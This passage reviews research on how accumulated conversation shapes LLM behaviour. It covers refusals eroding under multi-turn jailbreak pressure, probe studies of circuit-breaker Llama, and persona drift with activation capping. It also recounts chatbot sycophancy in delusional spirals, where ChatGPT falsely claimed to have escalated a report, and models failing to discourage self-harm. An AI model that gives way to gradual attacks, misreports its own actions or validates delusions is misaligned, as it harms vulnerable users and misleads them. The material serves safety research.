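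The instruction to obey the law had effects at least as large. When the first turn applied no pressure, Kimi K2.5 kept 9% of its compliant answers after the manager's order without the instruction and 100% with it. For Nemotron 3 Super, the share rose from 0% to 100%. As in *History Anchors*, a sentence in the system prompt could largely determine whether a model continued its earlier behavior.

The evidence that violations persist in the same way is weaker. Okamoto and colleagues report that Kimi corrected 62% of its unprompted violations when asked to double-check, but only 20% of those that came after the employee mentioned a tight budget. However, only the runs behind the second figure included an instruction to obey the law. When both sets of runs include it, the correction rate falls from 50% to 20%. Kimi also broke the rule in only about six of its 25 first answers under budget pressure,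 so 20% is roughly one correction. The correction rates for Mistral and GLM hardly changed.

Even if the fall is real, it could have a cause other than commitment to the first answer. The tight budget was still in the context when the employee asked Kimi to double-check, so Kimi might have favoured the cheap supplier even if it had judged the case afresh. When the employee instead told Kimi that the regulation required a certified supplier, it corrected all of these violations.

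## Refusals that weaken under repeated pressure

In the purchasing test, the employee pushed the model once, but a user can keep pushing for something a model has refused, and each of its replies stays in the context. Published attacks of this kind raise the harm gradually and build on the model's own earlier answers, and their reported success rates are high. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful text in 86% of malicious conversations.

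A high success rate doesn't show whether the model is yielding to a user who keeps asking or continuing from small concessions it has already made, and only the latter would be consistency bias.

### Fifty more requests

Attacks usually stop once they succeed, so they reveal little about what a model does after it has given way. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) continued each conversation even if the model gave way. They tested three open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation opened with one of two fixed requests, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original goal. The simulated user was therefore no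 more capable than its target, and the researchers did not optimise its messages.

A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Any harmless reply counted as safe, even if it wasn't a refusal.

Salmani and Lewis counted each message as one level of depth. The opening request was at depth 0, the model's answers were at odd depths and the user's later messages were at even depths. For the short conversations, the model wrote two answers to the request, the user wrote two replies to each answer, and this branching continued to depth 11. The result was a tree of 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations, each with six answers from the model. They built ten such trees for each model and request. They could not go much deeper this way because the number of branches doubles at every level, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request to depth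 101, where the model gives its fifty-first answer.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st answer | Safe at 6th answer | Safe at 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

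Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe answers fell by 47 percentage points between the first answer and the sixth, then by another 19 points over the next 45 answers.

The exact levels depend a good deal on the classifier. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, had two language models judge the final answers in replays of the same 182 adversarial conversations. One rated 99 of the answers unsafe and the other 51. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a classifier that reads the whole conversation may judge a late answer more harshly because of what came before it. Their study used two requests and one classifier, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

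### The user's persistence or the model's concessions

Repeated attempts alone would not produce this decline. Suppose a model gave an unsafe answer 5% of the time, regardless of the earlier conversation. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in 51 answers would be about 93%, but the share of safe answers would stay at 95% however long the conversation ran. So either the accumulated conversation was changing the model's answers, or the user's latest messages were becoming more effective.

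Salmani and Lewis looked for evidence of the second possibility by running the classifier on the simulated user's messages too. The messages generally became safer as the conversation went on. After depth 30 to 40, the classifier labelled around half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's answers kept getting worse. The researchers take this as a sign that the history matters and suggest that earlier concessions may make further ones more likely. But they warn that a message can seem harmless and still pursue a harmful goal. For example, once a model has given part of an answer, the user can ask for more detail without writing anything alarming.

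Conversation length alone is also unlikely to explain why refusals weaken. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) put unsafe questions to seven models at various points in harmless dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models, which were instructed to play fictional characters, refused more of the unsafe questions as the dialogues grew longer.

That leaves the user's messages and the model's replies, which accumulate together. The design of Salmani and Lewis cannot separate them, as they acknowledge. A suitable control would replay the same user messages with the model's earlier replies replaced by neutral text. The total rise in unsafe answers would then split into two parts:

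effect of the replies = P(unsafe | user's messages, original replies) − P(unsafe | user's messages, neutral replies)

effect of the user = P(unsafe | user's messages, neutral replies) − P(unsafe | opening request alone)

For example, the share of Llama's answers to the medical request that were unsafe rose from 0% to 57% by the sixth answer. If 20% were unsafe in the version with neutral replies, the user's messages would account for 20 points of the increase and the model's replies for 37. A further version that attributed the original replies to another assistant would measure how much it matters that the model wrote them itself.

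Li and colleagues applied this control to ordinary tasks by replaying them with "Acknowledged" in place of each reply. The effect varied widely by task. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. Across the four types of task graded pass or fail, the change turned 50.9% of failures into passes and 14.7% of passes into failures. Li and colleagues did not test safety, so their results don't establish whether the change would help or hurt there.

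The control would also be harder to design for harmful requests. "Acknowledged" is a neutral reply when a user adds a detail to a maths problem, but after a harmful request it could read as agreement. The user's later messages might also refer to replies that had been replaced. Running the replay with several replacements, including refusals, would show how much the results depend on which one is used.

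*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) found that inserting a refusal into the assistant's side of an adversarial conversation consistently lowered compliance with the same final request. Like the made-up refusals in the experiment that Jordan cites, the inserted refusal did not come from the model itself.

The user's words also matter. Subramanian and colleagues trained a tool to find which of them contributed most to an unsafe outcome. They deleted the top 15% of those words from adversarial conversations and had the model rewrite all its later replies. Of the conversations that ended unsafely without the deletion, 84.3% now ended safely, more than when they deleted random words. However, because the earlier replies also changed, the deletion could have affected the final answer directly or by preventing the concessions that led to it.

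*DailySafe* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping all the assistant's earlier replies fixed, although its users are not attackers. It edited one earlier user message in each of 60 conversations so that a risk either remained or disappeared. In one conversation, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. The final request was also the same in both versions of each conversation.

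| Model | Told the user to proceed, risk present | Told the user to proceed, risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

These current models clearly based their answers on what the user had said instead of simply continuing their earlier replies. But in half of the conversations those replies were only neutral acknowledgements, so the models had no position to maintain. A model that had already helped with a harmful request might behave differently.

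### How the model represents its final answer

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) measures how a model's internal activity changes as the conversation grows, using two versions of Llama 3 8B. The first was Meta's standard chat model. Other researchers had trained the second further with a method called circuit breakers, which interrupts harmful answers by pushing the model's internal representation of harmful text away from the original one.

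Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%. But in an automated test with ten harmful goals, a language model scored 54.2% of gradual attacks on the model with circuit breakers as successful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found these scores unreliable, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand and analysed those conversations.

They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to tell harmful exchanges from benign ones. For each version of Llama, they trained a probe on the activity at every token in the answers from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign exchanges, each consisting of a single request and answer. On held-out data, the probes were right at least 99.7% of the time. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which would allow tokens from the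 same answer into both the training and the test set.

The researchers then applied the probe to the final, harmful answer of each of the five conversations. They kept the words of that answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it:

h(k) = share of the final answer's tokens that the probe labels harmful when the context holds the last k exchanges

With k = 1, the model's input was only the last request and the answer. As k rose, h(k) tended to fall in both versions of Llama, usually with a sharp drop when the researchers added one earlier exchange. The probe therefore scored the same words as less harmful when more of the conversation preceded them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this is why the attacks succeed. No single request is explicitly harmful, so the model's activity stays in the region it occupies during ordinary exchanges, and neither the refusal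 training nor the circuit breakers take effect.

To find out which part of the history mattered, they compared four versions of the input:

| What came before the final answer | Share of its tokens labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | Low |
| The same conversation as one user message, without assistant markers | Nearly the same |
| The full conversation, with the assistant's earlier replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
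| Only a direct request for the harmful content | Consistently higher |

Without the assistant markers, the text contained the same words but no longer presented any of them as the model's own. If the final answer had looked benign because the model was continuing its own conduct, the probe should have labelled more of it harmful once the markers were gone, but it did not. The attacks also generally still worked, so the models' behaviour changed as little as their internal activity.

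Masking did the reverse. It kept the turns in place but stopped the model from using the words of its earlier replies. In some conversations, more of the final answer then registered as harmful, so the earlier replies had been making it look benign. In others, the researchers suspect the user's messages had most of the influence. Both results fit a content effect and give little support to an authorship effect.

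Both manipulations have flaws. Moving the replies into a user message could have weakened their influence because they were no longer the model's own, but strengthened it because they came from the user, and these effects could have cancelled out. The pasted conversation is also still recognisable as one with an assistant. The probe gives each token one of two labels, so it doesn't detect shifts in the model's activity that leave the label unchanged.

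Masking the earlier replies may not remove all of their influence, because the user's later messages refer back to them. Li and colleagues found evidence of a similar indirect route in Qwen3-14B. On function-calling tasks, hiding an earlier reply from all later text had a significant effect, but hiding it only from the final answer did not.

The sample also has only five conversations, all using one kind of attack on 8-billion-parameter models. All the attacks succeeded, and without failed ones for comparison, there is no way to tell whether a low h(k) makes a model comply or is just typical of long conversations.

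### What the probe may be detecting

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their probe may respond to something other than harm. The probe was trained on single exchanges, so an answer late in a conversation could differ from the training data for many reasons. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for detecting malicious requests relied on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. Simple methods that count short word sequences performed about as well as the probes.

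A probe's readings can also change meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues used short contexts to train a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. They then replayed longer conversations in which the assistant makes strange claims, for instance that it is a god. For questions on the conversation's topic, the readings reversed, so true answers registered as false. Readings for general science questions hardly changed. If probes for harm behave the same way, a low reading late in a conversation doesn't show that the model would have represented the answer as harmless at the start.

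In this experiment too, the model's internal activity changed even though Gemma had not written the earlier text. The replayed text appeared in Gemma's turns, and the readings reversed much as they did when the researchers held a similar conversation with Gemma itself.

A larger study of attacks seems to contradict the Microsoft result. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) applied three automated attack methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from benign ones as they went on. The difference was clearest when the model read the full conversation, and generally smaller when the researchers removed the history or merged the conversation into one message. They conclude that the attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model.

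Husieva and Alvarez recorded activity at the end of the user's message, before the model answered, while Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded it during the answer. Husieva and Alvarez also took their measure of harm partly from long conversations, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probe only on single exchanges. A model could therefore carry plenty of information about harm that a probe trained on single exchanges misses. The later turns of an attack may also be more explicit, which would make them easier to tell apart from benign ones.

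A model might represent a conversation as harmful and answer anyway. Husieva and Alvarez estimated a second direction in the models' activity, as a stand-in for refusal, from the difference between attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. This direction was only weakly related to the direction for harm. A defence that only checks for signs of harm would therefore not show whether the model was about to refuse.

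An earlier exchange doesn't weaken every such signal by much. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a detector based on refusal-related activity responded to 93.0% of harmful requests that came alone and 89.5% of those that followed one benign exchange on a related topic. The sharp drop that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw after adding one exchange was probably due more to the content of that exchange than to its presence, though the two signals may not be comparable.

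### Harmful text in the assistant's turns

Results on authorship are less uniform for newer models. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice and then asked unrelated questions. When they presented the advice as a log of an assistant's responses, the model gave misaligned answers, such as ones expressing harmful values, 3.9% of the time. The rate rose to 52.3% when they also asked it to continue in the same style. When they presented the same advice as documents, the rates were 0% without the request and 68.0% with it. The request to continue therefore had a much larger effect than presenting the advice as an assistant's work, which made little difference.

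The researchers then put harmful advice either in real assistant turns or in the output of a software tool, and asked the models to continue the pattern. Gemini did so in both cases, but Grok 4.1 largely resisted when the advice came from the tool, so it mattered to Grok's response whether the text appeared to be its own. Several other models had responded the same way whether harmful advice was presented as examples to follow or as documents, so Liu and colleagues treat the whole effect as specific to certain models.

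Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions more leniently, which also suggests that it matters whether a model wrote the earlier answers itself. But they asked models to rate the risk of an action the models had apparently already taken, whereas a model under repeated pressure has to decide what to write next. A model could be lenient about its past answers without being any more likely to give another harmful one.

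## Drift in long conversations without an attacker

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he talked with it for 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks was not trying to get around any safeguard. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times analysis of the transcript syndicated in DT Next, reports that Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, which means the model wrote more than nine-tenths of the text.

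Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also analysed the transcript. He sampled 200 of ChatGPT's messages and rated them with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. More than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. These results point to sycophancy, but another part of the transcript looks more like consistency bias. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that Brooks eventually stopped believing in the formula and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter, which it cannot do. It repeated the claim when Brooks questioned it, and a few hours later it told him that it had submitted several critical flags. These later replies were consistent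 with the first false claim, but sycophancy could also explain them, since Brooks presumably wanted to hear that the conversation had been reported.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, said that chatbots flatter users and also build on the conversation so far, the way improvising actors add to a scene. To test whether other models would do the same, the reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and asked for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they joined. Neither had written the earlier replies, so the pattern did not depend on a model having written them.

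When Brooks described the discovery to Gemini in a new conversation, Gemini estimated the chance that it was true at close to 0%. The earlier context clearly mattered, but we can't tell from this comparison which part mattered, because the new conversation left out both ChatGPT's replies and most of what Brooks had written.

### The user's influence and the chatbot's

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to estimate the two influences separately. They collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of them from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. For the chatbot's messages,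 it has this form:

log-odds(delusional) = baseline + β₁ × (user's earlier delusional messages) + β₂ × (chatbot's earlier delusional messages)

Each earlier message counts for less as the conversation moves on. The half-life is the number of turns after which its influence has halved.

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
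| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect, but that effect faded quickly. Given how fast these effects fade, a chatbot's own message influences its replies more than a user's message does after little more than one turn. The effects of successive messages add up, so the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences on average, at 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message.

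This is the most direct evidence from real conversations that a model's own text sustains drift, but it comes from observation, not an experiment. A subject that lasts for several turns would make the chatbot's messages resemble each other even if none of them affected the next. The calculation also includes only whether each user message states a delusion, so a user who continues the subject without stating one appears to have no influence. The labelling model read the three messages before each one it labelled, which may have made neighbouring labels agree too often.

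Many of the same researchers used such logs to test newer models in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users and had each model write a reply at every user turn. They discarded each reply before moving on, so the earlier assistant turns always came from the original chatbot. GPT-4o produced delusion-related replies, including claims to be sentient, in 50.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. The rate for the original replies was 86.2%, but the researchers had chosen the excerpts because they contained such behaviour, so new replies would be expected to show less of it.

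Moore and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 more of the preceding conversation. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. To test whether the model was just copying a growing number of bad replies, they held constant the share of earlier assistant turns that showed the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 percentage points and that of replies professing friendship, love or a special bond by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. Copying earlier bad replies therefore does not fully explain the increases. The user's messages may have contributed, since the calculation did not control for how delusional they had become.

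### What OpenAI acknowledged and changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes an example in which ChatGPT correctly gives a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages eventually gives an answer that violates its safeguards. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

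OpenAI made a larger change in May 2026. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge gradually and introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation into another for a limited time. In internal tests of difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unclear.

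These changes make the model give more weight to what a user has revealed, but they may do little about its tendency to follow its own earlier replies, and they do not cover delusions like Brooks's. Long tasks without a user can also expose problems that shorter tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods, after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught.

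### Moving away from the assistant persona

Chat training teaches a model to adopt a particular persona, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how far a model has moved from that persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B (with reasoning turned off) and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For every character they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers, and a second model removed answers that were out of character. They averaged the model's internal activity over the tokens of the remaining answers. They did the same for answers to the same questions that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

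assistant axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity in other roles

Projecting the model's activity during any reply onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model is acting as the assistant and low when it is acting as someone else. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the low end, the models were more willing to adopt other identities, and a strong push often made them write in a mystical or theatrical style.

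Three other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or questioned the models about their own nature. None of the users was trying to break the models' safeguards.

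To find the cause of the drift, Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

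That conclusion may understate the influence of earlier replies. Suppose that each reply stayed close to the position of the one before. The movements would then be small and hard to predict, as the researchers found. The user's message would still predict the position, because it shows whether the conversation is about code or about grief. A better test would use both predictors:

position of reply = a + b × (user's latest message) + c × (position of previous reply)

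If c were well above zero, the previous reply would contain information that the user's message did not. Even that would not fully separate the model's contribution from the user's, because users are often responding to what the model has just written.

One of the study's examples suggests that a model's earlier answers need not determine its later ones. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen's position returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful question in half the attempts, although its earlier harmful answers were still in the context.

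### Position, harm and activation capping

A model can drift from the assistant persona into a harmless character, so Lu and colleagues tested whether drift was connected to harmful answers. They gave the models a role and an innocuous question, then followed the answer with a harmful request. They used 2,750 openings and 440 requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Answers near the assistant end very rarely preceded a harmful one. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end but the demon gave more harmful answers. The role instruction was still in the context at the second turn, so it may have caused both the position of the first answer and the harm in the second.

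The researchers also developed a remedy called activation capping, which prevents the model's position from falling below a chosen minimum. At each token, it changes the activity h in certain layers as follows:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10 and the position is 6, the bracket equals −4 and the formula adds four units along the axis, which brings the position up to 10. If the position is already 12, nothing changes. The best results came from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, with τ set at the 25th percentile of positions in the original answers. That percentile is close to the assistant's typical position.

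Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests with prompts that use a role to draw them out. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings from many candidates using these same tests, so the trade-off might be somewhat less favourable on new ones. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, and they did not try it on reasoning models or the most capable models of the time.

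The evidence on gradual drift consists of a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they had awakened Qwen and mentioned that their relatives were worried. Without capping, the model told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. With capping and the same user messages, it responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. However, capping was active from the first turn, so by the end the conversation history also contained better replies from the model. Capping only the last reply in the original conversation would show how much of the improvement came from the cap and how much from the changed history.

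### Beliefs after debate, reading and research

Context can also change the opinions a model expresses. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. They measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose a side. To measure behaviour, they had it choose actions, often through software tools, and another model judged which side those actions favoured.

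In two of the tasks, a model spent ten rounds either debating another model or listening to it try to persuade it. The topics were moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the other two tasks, the model read texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched those figures online, and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, first for stated beliefs and then for behaviour.

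| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Some answers would have changed even without a task, so the smallest figures are weak evidence that the tasks had an effect. After reading, stated beliefs generally moved towards the politics of the text, so those shifts were not just noise. Grok 4, which did only the reading and research tasks, changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs after reading.

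Consistency bias does not easily explain the debate results. Each model argued for a side, so its own turns gave it reasons to keep its view, yet GPT-5 changed its stated belief more than half the time. Its partner's arguments apparently outweighed its own. But if a model concedes a point in the third of ten rounds, that concession stays in its context for the remaining seven, and consistency bias would then favour the new view. In the persuasion task, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Removing the model's replies before asking the final question would show whether its concessions contributed to the change.

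In the reading tests, the accumulated text consisted of documents written by other people, so the models' own output could not have caused the shifts. Research involved the models' own notes and reports, yet in all six models tested, stated beliefs changed less after research than after reading. The models kept only short excerpts of what they found during research, so they may have taken in less material.

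Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular passages caused the shifts. They masked the sentences most closely related to each question and repeated the reading task with two models. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. Masking them reduced DeepSeek V3.1's shift from 16.7% to 6.7%, but with other texts and smaller masks, the shift sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. The researchers attribute the shifts mainly to the overall framing of the texts, though selecting sentences by similar wording can miss arguments that bear on a question indirectly.

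### Models talking to each other

Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 often ended in what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what the other just expressed, so a small initial leaning grows. If so, agreeing with its partner and staying consistent with itself push the model in the same direction.

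Ko and Geiping looked for such recurring end states, which they call attractors, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Conversations between copies of the same model started out alike, then separated into regions typical of each model. Similar regions appeared when the researchers gave both copies neutral roles and when they repeated selected debates. But the models did not generally become more extreme. With neutral roles, each settled at its own level of support for the proposition.

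The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each was drawn towards its partner:

pull on A = (A's movement towards B's usual endpoint) / (distance between the usual endpoints of A and B)

A pull of 0 means that the model ended at its usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that it ended at its partner's. The average was 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.266 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures probably overstate the partner's influence. The usual endpoint would vary somewhat if the conversation that produced it were repeated, and this random variation makes the average pull positive even when the partner has no effect.

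Separate ratings of conversational style support the finding that partners influence each other. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners did so more often with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Partners had little influence on Haiku, which could mean that it follows the style of its own earlier turns, or that training gave it a style it would use whatever those turns contained. Replacing Haiku's earlier turns with another model's replies and then letting Haiku continue would help distinguish these explanations.

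The models' stances did not consistently follow their earlier arguments either. After each turn, the researchers asked the models how strongly they supported the proposition. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had been assigned. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose the proposition came to support it after arguing against it in earlier turns. Grok 4.1 strongly supported the proposition throughout.

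## Inferring a character from the conversation so far

A model trained on text by millions of writers will predict a text better if it can work out what kind of person wrote it. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models learn to do this by estimating a writer's beliefs and goals from the text so far and using the estimate to predict what comes next. The hypothesis for chats is that the model implicitly estimates which persona is speaking in the assistant turns and updates that estimate with each turn.

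The model need not settle on one persona. Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in their 2023 paper *Role Play with Large Language Models*. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then asks the model to reveal it and regenerates that reply several times. The model may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier answers. It never chose an object, and its answers only narrowed the possibilities. Each turn of an ordinary conversation may narrow the range of personas in the same way. A harmful answer would make personas that give harmful answers more probable, and so increase the chance of another harmful answer.

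### Updating the odds turn by turn

Let c be a persona that complies with harmful requests and c′ the ordinary assistant, and suppose there are no others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of c after the turns x₁ to xₙ is:

p(c | x₁…xₙ) = p(c) p(x₁…xₙ | c) / p(x₁…xₙ)

The same formula holds for c′, with the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds. If the turns are independent once the persona is known, their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

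log [p(c | x₁…xₙ) / p(c′ | x₁…xₙ)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which depends on training and on any system prompt. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one turn. It is positive if the turn is more typical of c, negative if it is more typical of c′, and zero if it is equally typical of both. A total of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ), an S-shaped function of L called a sigmoid.

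Suppose the prior odds of the harmful persona are 1 to 1,000 and each turn triples them:

| Turns | Odds | Probability of the harmful persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9 to 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 81 to 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 729 to 1,000 | 42% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 1,000 | 69% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 1,000 | 87% |

Every turn adds the same 1.1 to the log-odds, but the probability rises by about 7 percentage points over the first four turns and by 27 points between the sixth and the seventh. The change looks even more abrupt if the model always picks its most probable output, because it then answers as the assistant through the sixth turn and as the other persona from the seventh. A steady build-up of evidence can therefore look like a sudden flip. Models with different priors would flip at different turns, which could explain the differing thresholds in *History Anchors*. If the evidence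 keeps coming, a lower prior only delays the flip. At prior odds of one to a million, it would come at the thirteenth turn instead of the seventh.

Recovery should also be gradual, because contrary evidence has to cancel the evidence that has built up. In the Qwen conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, refusals recovered only partly, as predicted, but the model's activity returned to the assistant range as soon as the subject changed.

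Like the self-delusion theory, this account explains consistency bias without an authorship effect, because p(xᵢ | c) is the same whether the model generated the text or an experimenter planted it. The account is compatible with an effect of labels, because a reply attributed to another assistant is weaker evidence about the persona now speaking. It is harder to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' finding that a model rated its own patches leniently but not GPT-5's patches in the same position, unless the model could tell from their style that the planted patches were not its own.

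### Fitting the curve to behaviour

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such a curve. It used 1,000 questions for each of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each question gives a statement and asks the model whether it would say it. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of each set and "no" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

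The researchers filled the context with up to 128 questions already answered as the persona would answer them, and measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would give the persona's answer to a new question. As the number of answered questions grew, this probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, matching the predicted sigmoid curve.

Later examples, however, raised the log-odds by less than earlier ones, so the researchers discounted them, writing the evidence from N examples as γN^(1−α). With α at 0 there is no discount, and with α at 0.5 it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. Some discounting is reasonable, because a twentieth answer of the same kind adds little to what the first nineteen revealed. In the invented example, an α of 0.5 would delay the flip from the seventh turn to the fortieth.

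Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. They computed the average difference in activity between two contrasting sets of prompts, one of which matched the persona, and added m times that difference while the model was running. Their full equation is:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

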